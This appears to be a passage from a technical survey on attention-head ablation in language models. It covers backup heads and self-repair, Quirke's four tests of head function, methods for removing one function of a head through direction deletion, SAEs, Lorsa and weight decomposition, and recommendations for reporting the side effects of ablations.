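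Researchers have studied backup heads most closely in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three "name mover" heads raise the score of "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that "Mary" normally scores 2.57 logits higher than "John", and that removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects of all these heads would suggest.

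Gong and colleagues prove that a fully inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head if we examine each head only in the intact model. They therefore measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{growth} = \text{effect of removal without the main heads} - \text{effect of removal with them}$$

If we pick one of the eight known backups and one other head at random, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it ranked the backup higher only about 40% of the time, so the method was finding backups for the original three heads in particular.

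Off-target tests can easily miss a backup. Suppose a developer removes a set of arithmetic heads, one of which is a backup for finding names. Performance on names won't change, so the ablation will seem to have affected only arithmetic, but the model has lost part of its protection against a later ablation. Heads are also labeled backups based on one test, and Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, these heads sometimes move names even when no head is missing.

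Researchers disagree about whether other components take over when one is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that some components always oppose the removed component's signal, and that this opposition disappears with the signal. For example, the copy-suppressing head L10H7 has less to suppress when earlier heads stop promoting a word. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal in four models that judged statements true or false. Within the normal range, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to the signal, as their account predicts, instead of switching on once it had gone. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. But the sample isn't representative, because they chose components whose outputs were linked to words for truth and falsity. Most were also neurons or directions in the weights, not whole heads.

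*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that weaker suppression was only part of GPT-2 XL's response to losing its ten top retrieval heads. Other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits. Known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this and the remaining components for 0.51. Some of those remaining components may also have been opposing the signal before the retrieval heads were removed.

A small loss after an ablation doesn't show that a head has no second function. Measuring what the head adds directly to Y answers can reveal a hidden contribution, but this works mainly for late heads, because early heads add little to the answer directly. In Pythia-410M, Rivière and Trott disabled six heads that attended reliably to word-sense cues. The damage was visible in the first twelve layers, but by the final layers it was no larger than the damage from disabling other heads.

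### Quirke's four tests

In the preprint that supplied several of the examples above, Quirke asks how much evidence we need before saying what a head does. He ran up to four tests on heads from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, with 25 prompts for each kind of task.

The first test is the selectivity screen. Sets of five heads passed it cleanly in 13 of 18 cases. In two more, the damage was greatest on the target but also spread more widely, and the other three failed. The strongest clean case was time arithmetic in Qwen, with damage of 1.875 nats on the target and at most 0.486 elsewhere.

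Next, Quirke tested whether a simple classifier could identify the type of task from the selected heads' outputs. It was right between 76% and 93% of the time, depending on the model and task, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well. Information about the task seems to be available in much of the model, so being able to read it from a head's output does not show that the model uses that output.

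In the third test, he zeroed a head everywhere and then restored its normal output at some positions in the same prompt. The result is the share of the damage that this repairs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage before restoring} - \text{damage after restoring}}{\text{damage before restoring}}$$

L0H0 is the leading head in Qwen's time-arithmetic set. Restoring its output in the question repaired 0.82 of the damage from removing it, while restoring its output at the answer repaired 0.06. The head is therefore needed while the model reads the question, but we can't tell from this whether it identifies the operation or just passes on general information about the prompt.

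The last test can separate these possibilities by moving a head's output into another prompt. Moving L0H0's output from an addition question into a subtraction question made the addition answer more likely by 1.209 nats, but the control, where both questions used the same operation, gave 1.338 nats. Impossible answers in the same format also became more likely. The head seems to carry broad context from the prompt. Other tasks could also need that context, so the 0.486 nats of off-target damage in this set is weak evidence for a second function.

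Other heads also passed the third test and failed the fourth:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired by restoring the question | Effect of transfer on the other question's answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
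| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

These failures don't prove that no head carries an operation. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task, and the results for heads lack complete error estimates. He also checked whether the method could detect a signal known to exist. A function vector, which represents a task learned from examples, raised Qwen's success on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. It had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, which is the harder condition and the one used to test the heads. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in one of three training runs, but the other two runs hadn't formed a compact signal to transfer. The operation could also be spread over many heads or stored in MLPs,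 which Quirke didn't test.

### What each result allows us to conclude

The case for a second function is strongest when different behaviours of the head cause the two losses. The experiment that blocked head 1.4's attention at one position at a time came close to showing this. In the table below, an experimenter has chosen a head for capability X and wants to know whether it also has a function for capability Y.

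| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing the head damages X and Y, with no further tests | The head matters for both under this ablation; every explanation above remains possible |
| On inputs that separate a simple step from the proposed second function, the head follows the simple step | X and Y share a step |
| Y recovers when the model has the correct result of X | Y depends on X |
| Unrelated text suffers about as much as Y | The head supports general operation |
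| Zero ablation damages Y, but mean and resample ablation over varied text do not | The damage to Y is probably an artefact of zeroing |
| Y recovers when the question requires a different answer format | The head affects the format of the answer |
| Y stays damaged in all these tests, and a different behaviour of the head causes each loss | The head has a second function |
| Y is undamaged, but the head adds directly to the right answers | The head contributes to Y, and other components compensate |
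| Y is undamaged until other heads are also missing | The head may be a backup for Y |
| A classifier can read information about Y from the head | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Restoring the head's output in the same prompt repairs Y | The head is needed at those positions, for an unknown reason |
| Moving the output to another prompt transfers the operation, and matched controls do not | The head carries information specific to that operation |
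| Moving the output has no more effect than the controls | There is no evidence that the head carries the operation, but it might still do so |

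## Removing one function of a head and keeping the others

Zeroing a head removes all its functions. If the head writes the output of each function in a different direction, deleting one direction should remove that function and keep the rest.

### Deleting an output direction

Suppose the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions in which the unwanted function writes. We replace the head's output $h$ with

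$$h' = (I - UU^{\top})\,h$$

The product $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of the output that lies in those directions, and subtracting it leaves the rest unchanged. The invented head from earlier writes whether the subject is plural along $o_1$ and whether the speaker is a woman along $o_2$. To remove its first function, we let $U$ consist of $o_1$ alone. The last column of the table shows what happens if we also delete $q_1 k_1^{\top}$, the rule that makes the head attend to subjects.

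| Current token | Original output | $o_1$ deleted | $o_1$ and the subject rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb outside a quotation | $0.993\,o_1 + 0.002\,o_2$ | $0.002\,o_2$ | $0.250\,o_2$ |
| Another word inside a quotation | $0.002\,o_1 + 0.993\,o_2$ | $0.993\,o_2$ | $0.993\,o_2$ |
| Verb inside a quotation | $0.499\,o_1 + 0.499\,o_2$ | $0.499\,o_2$ | $0.993\,o_2$ |
| Neither | $0.250\,o_1 + 0.250\,o_2$ | $0.250\,o_2$ | $0.250\,o_2$ |

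Deleting $o_1$ removes the first function everywhere, but the second still runs at half strength at a verb inside a quotation, because the matching rules haven't changed. Deleting the subject rule as well solves this, but then no rule matches at verbs outside quotations, so the head spreads its attention evenly and writes some unneeded information about the speaker.

The edit works only if the two output directions are far enough apart. If their cosine similarity is *c*, a later component that reads along $o_2$ receives $1 - c^2$ of the second function's signal after we delete $o_1$. That is 75% when the directions are 120 degrees apart, but only 19% when *c* is 0.9. A function that writes in many directions, such as induction, is also hard to remove. If it uses all of the head's directions, deleting them is the same as zeroing the head.

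The edit also fails if a capability we want to keep, such as translation into French, needs the same signal.

### Singular directions

In a real head, we first have to find the directions. One option is singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, $\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$. Each piece reads along one direction $v_k$ and writes along one direction $u_k$ with strength $\sigma_k$. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions.

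Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, did this for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. They gave each piece a mask between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to be as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions on one task close to normal. When they reduced a piece of an OV circuit or an MLP, they replaced the removed part with the piece's value on a similar prompt with a different answer. The table gives their results, where "exact match" is presumably the share of prompts on which the reduced and full models give the same answer.

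| Task | Pieces removed | Accuracy, before → after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 91.3% | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Predicting a larger number | 95.2% | not given | 0.33 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.86 |

The paper describes the impact on the last two tasks as minimal, but an exact match of 0.33 is low. Several numbers can be correct in that task, so some of the changed answers may still be right. More importantly, the experiment shows that a few pieces are enough to perform a task, but not that removing only those pieces would leave other capabilities intact.

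Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also examined the pieces of head 9.6, which helps with the name task. One piece separates names from words for actions, with an average activation of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words for actions. Another responds to names, more strongly at the first mention (5.22 for "Kevin") than at a later one (2.07). A third responds mainly to the first token of a text. The first two could be steps in a single function that finds names, so they aren't clear evidence of unrelated functions.

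Singular directions don't have to match functions at all. The invented head has two equally strong output terms, so its matrix has more than one valid decomposition:

$$o_1v_1^{\top} + o_2v_2^{\top} = \tfrac{1}{2}(o_1+o_2)(v_1+v_2)^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{2}(o_1-o_2)(v_1-v_2)^{\top}$$

If the algorithm returned the version on the right, deleting either piece would halve both functions and mix up their signals. When the strengths differ, the decomposition is unique. However, its directions must be perpendicular, and the directions of a head's functions may not be. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi say they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to meaningful functions.

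### Features of the attention output

The directions that a sparse autoencoder finds don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the output has dimensions. Kissane and colleagues write the combined output of a layer's heads as

$$z = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature *i*, $d_i$ is its direction, *b* is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. To remove a feature, we can subtract $f_i d_i$. To remove it from one head only, we can subtract just that head's slice of $d_i$.

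The side effects depend on what we do with $\varepsilon$. If we replace *z* with the SAE's reconstruction and drop the error, the model gets worse before we have removed anything. Kissane and colleagues measure this cost as

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{normal}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's loss when the layer's attention output is zero. In GPT-2 small, the result ranges from 76% to 99%, depending on the layer. Suppose zeroing a layer's heads raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 nats. A recovery of 80% then means a loss of 3.1 nats, which is a noticeable cost on all text. Keeping $\varepsilon$ avoids this cost, but the error may contain part of the function we wanted to remove.

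A feature can also combine unrelated contributions from different heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) addresses this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by letting each feature read from only one head. A feature then can't be active both when one head detects a shape and when another detects a written word. The argument holds only if heads divide the work between them. Kissane and colleagues instead trained on all the heads together so that they could find features that several heads write jointly.

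### Rebuilding the layer from smaller heads

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace an attention layer with thousands of small heads that each write in only one direction. They call this Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, and train it to reproduce the original layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 small heads replace a layer's 32 original heads, and only 128 are active at each token. We could then remove a function by leaving out the small heads that carry it.

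In Pythia-160M, separate small heads handle succession and acronyms, whereas one ordinary head in the larger Pythia-1.4B does both. But about a quarter of the small heads correspond to several original heads. For example, one small head that predicts "you" by induction draws almost equally on two original heads in layer 5, so deleting its direction from only one of them would leave about half of the function intact.

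Lorsa doesn't separate the QK circuits as well as it separates the outputs. In Llama, the small heads share query and key weights in groups of 128, so we can't change where one head attends without changing where the others in its group attend. He and colleagues tried giving the small heads narrower QK circuits of their own, but this made the reconstruction much worse. Most of the small heads are also inactive.

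Multi-token transcoders, such as the one Jermyn and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model, keep the original attention patterns and let each feature use its own mixture of them. Because the patterns are fixed, removing a feature can't free the attention it was taking from another function, as in the third row of the first table.

### Functions that break into many pieces

SAEs, Lorsa and multi-token transcoders all build the attention output from pieces that each write in one direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this breaks up functions that need many directions, such as succession and copying. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features for induction, each for a different next token. If an experimenter deletes the known succession features, the model may no longer continue from 16 to 17 but still continue from 23 to 24.

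The pieces can also have unexpected functions. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three of the small heads found by He and colleagues together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Deleting the third would leave 34, 35 and 36 as candidates, so the answer might be wrong by one or two, although the model could still fetch numbers.

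The QK circuits in these methods can still have a high rank. Luger and colleagues suspect that pieces with rank one in both the QK and OV circuits couldn't reproduce every real head well. They suggest that most functions might fit in pieces of rank two to six, but some could need nearly the full rank of a head. They expect a good decomposition to split the line-width head into three pieces and leave the answer-selection head as a single high-rank piece.

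### Editing pieces of the weights

Breaking up the query and key matrices as well makes it possible to delete a matching rule. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece that together make several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens. Deleting that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting most other query pieces changed average attention very little. The edit removes one function from every head that shares it and leaves the heads' other rules in place. However, the experiment measured attention, so it doesn't show which capabilities would suffer.

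The method also avoids the kind of splitting that comes from making more pieces available. It always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when given between half and four times the usual number, while the transcoders tested for comparison used nearly all their available features. Each piece still has rank one, so a complex function may need several.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, link each piece of a weight matrix to a feature that it reads or writes. They applied this to head 8.6 of GPT-2 small, which helps the model avoid answering with a repeated name. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the weights strongly suppressed the attention pattern behind this function. They did the same for the induction pattern of head 5.5, but those pieces stood for "names" and "tokens after names" in general, so they were too broad to remove induction for "John"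 alone.

Cao and colleagues measured side effects in one attention layer of Qwen3-8B. They chose a target feature in the layer's output, removed the pieces of the layer's weights estimated to affect it most, and divided the change in the target by the change in all other features. This ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed the same number of random pieces, but it was still only 0.053, so the other features changed about 19 times as much as the target. There are presumably many other features, so each may have changed only slightly. When Cao and colleagues applied the method of Bushnaq and colleagues to the same layer, it did no better than removing random pieces (0.9 times their ratio), so its success in a four-layer model may not carry over to larger models.

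### Ablating a head only in some contexts

We may not need to find any directions if a head's functions occur on different kinds of input. Ablating the line-width head only when the current token is a newline should remove its newline function and keep its functions for years and split words. The experiment on head 1.4 used the same principle by blocking the head's attention at one position at a time.

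This approach can't separate functions that run on the same token, such as a verb inside a quotation. It also needs a reliable way to detect the unwanted function, and the visible text may not be enough. In the passage about Zambia, for example, a head attended to the word "a" partly because an earlier head had stored information there.

### Edits that act through an unused path

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi flipped GPT-2 small's choice between "he" and "she" every time by changing the activation along fixed directions. Such a result shows that a direction can control an answer, but not that the model normally uses it to do so. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how misleading such results can be.

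Their example combines two perpendicular directions in a component's activations. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on later components. The second could change the answer, but it has the same value on both prompts. Suppose the activations along these directions are (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. An experimenter tests the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and gives B the value that A has along it. The activation on B becomes (0, 1). Because the value along the second direction has changed from 0 to 1, the answer changes as if the experimenter had found where the model stores the information.

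Removing a direction can have the same problem. If we remove $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the activation on B, we get (−0.5, 0.5), which again activates a direction that was inactive before. We might then mistake the effects of this disturbance for the loss of a function.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small, where an optimisation method picked out a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to store the positions of names, although the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does carry this information, and they argue that edits there are less prone to the illusion. A head writes directly into the residual stream, so edits to its output are probably safer than edits inside an MLP, but later layers may still not use some of the directions it writes.

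We can check whether the model uses a direction by removing the part that can't affect later components and repeating the edit with what remains. If the model uses the direction, the edit should still work. In the example, what remains is the second direction, which has the same value on both prompts, so the effect disappears.

### Progress on splitting a real head

In January 2026, Kadem and Zheng called isolating the functions of a single head an open research challenge. In May, Luger and colleagues still listed splitting the line-width head into three single-function heads as work they would like to see. In September, Cao and colleagues came close in one respect by changing one function inside head 8.6, but a full split would also have to account for everything else the head does.

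To find out whether finer edits cause less off-target damage, researchers would need to remove the same capability by deleting a head and by deleting one direction within it, then compare the side effects at equal damage to the target. Deleting one direction removes less than deleting the head, so it will usually do less damage of every kind. Suppose deleting a head lowers a model's arithmetic score by 40 points and its code score by 12, while deleting one direction lowers them by 10 and 3. Both edits do the same damage to code for each point of arithmetic they remove. Cao and colleagues measured side effects on features, not capabilities, so their results can't settle this question.

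### What a report of an ablation should contain

Whichever level researchers choose, readers can judge an ablation only if they can see what else it damaged. A report should include:

- **Every set of heads tested on every capability.** Six capabilities give a table of 36 results, from which readers can find the worst off-target loss themselves. The table should include close relatives of the target, such as code for maths heads, and more than one answer format.
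- **Random sets of the same size from the same layers.** Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B and found average losses below 3% on seven of eight benchmarks. If most of the chosen heads come from two layers, random heads from the whole model are too easy a comparison, because any heads in those layers might matter.
- **More than one kind of ablation, for the other capabilities as well as the target.** When Bair and colleagues replaced zero ablation of the maths heads with mean ablation, the loss on general benchmarks stayed at 1.0 point. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses another variant, which records all attention patterns in a normal run and keeps them fixed while removing the heads. This excludes damage caused by later heads attending to the wrong places. In that study, it gave similar results to ordinary zeroing.
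- **Loss on general text, with the worst cases listed.** An average can hide a lost function. If one token in a thousand becomes 2 nats harder to predict, the average loss rises by only 0.002 nats.
- **The heads and tests left out beforehand.** If researchers exclude universal heads, or control tasks that share heads with the target, they should name them and give the results for them.
- **The exact version of the model.** In the 14M model that Rivière and Trott studied, disabling one head did more harm early in training and disabling another did more harm later, so a list of heads may be out of date after further training.
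- **For edits below the level of the head, the number of directions removed and two comparisons.** One is with random directions from the same head, and the other is with ablating the whole head.
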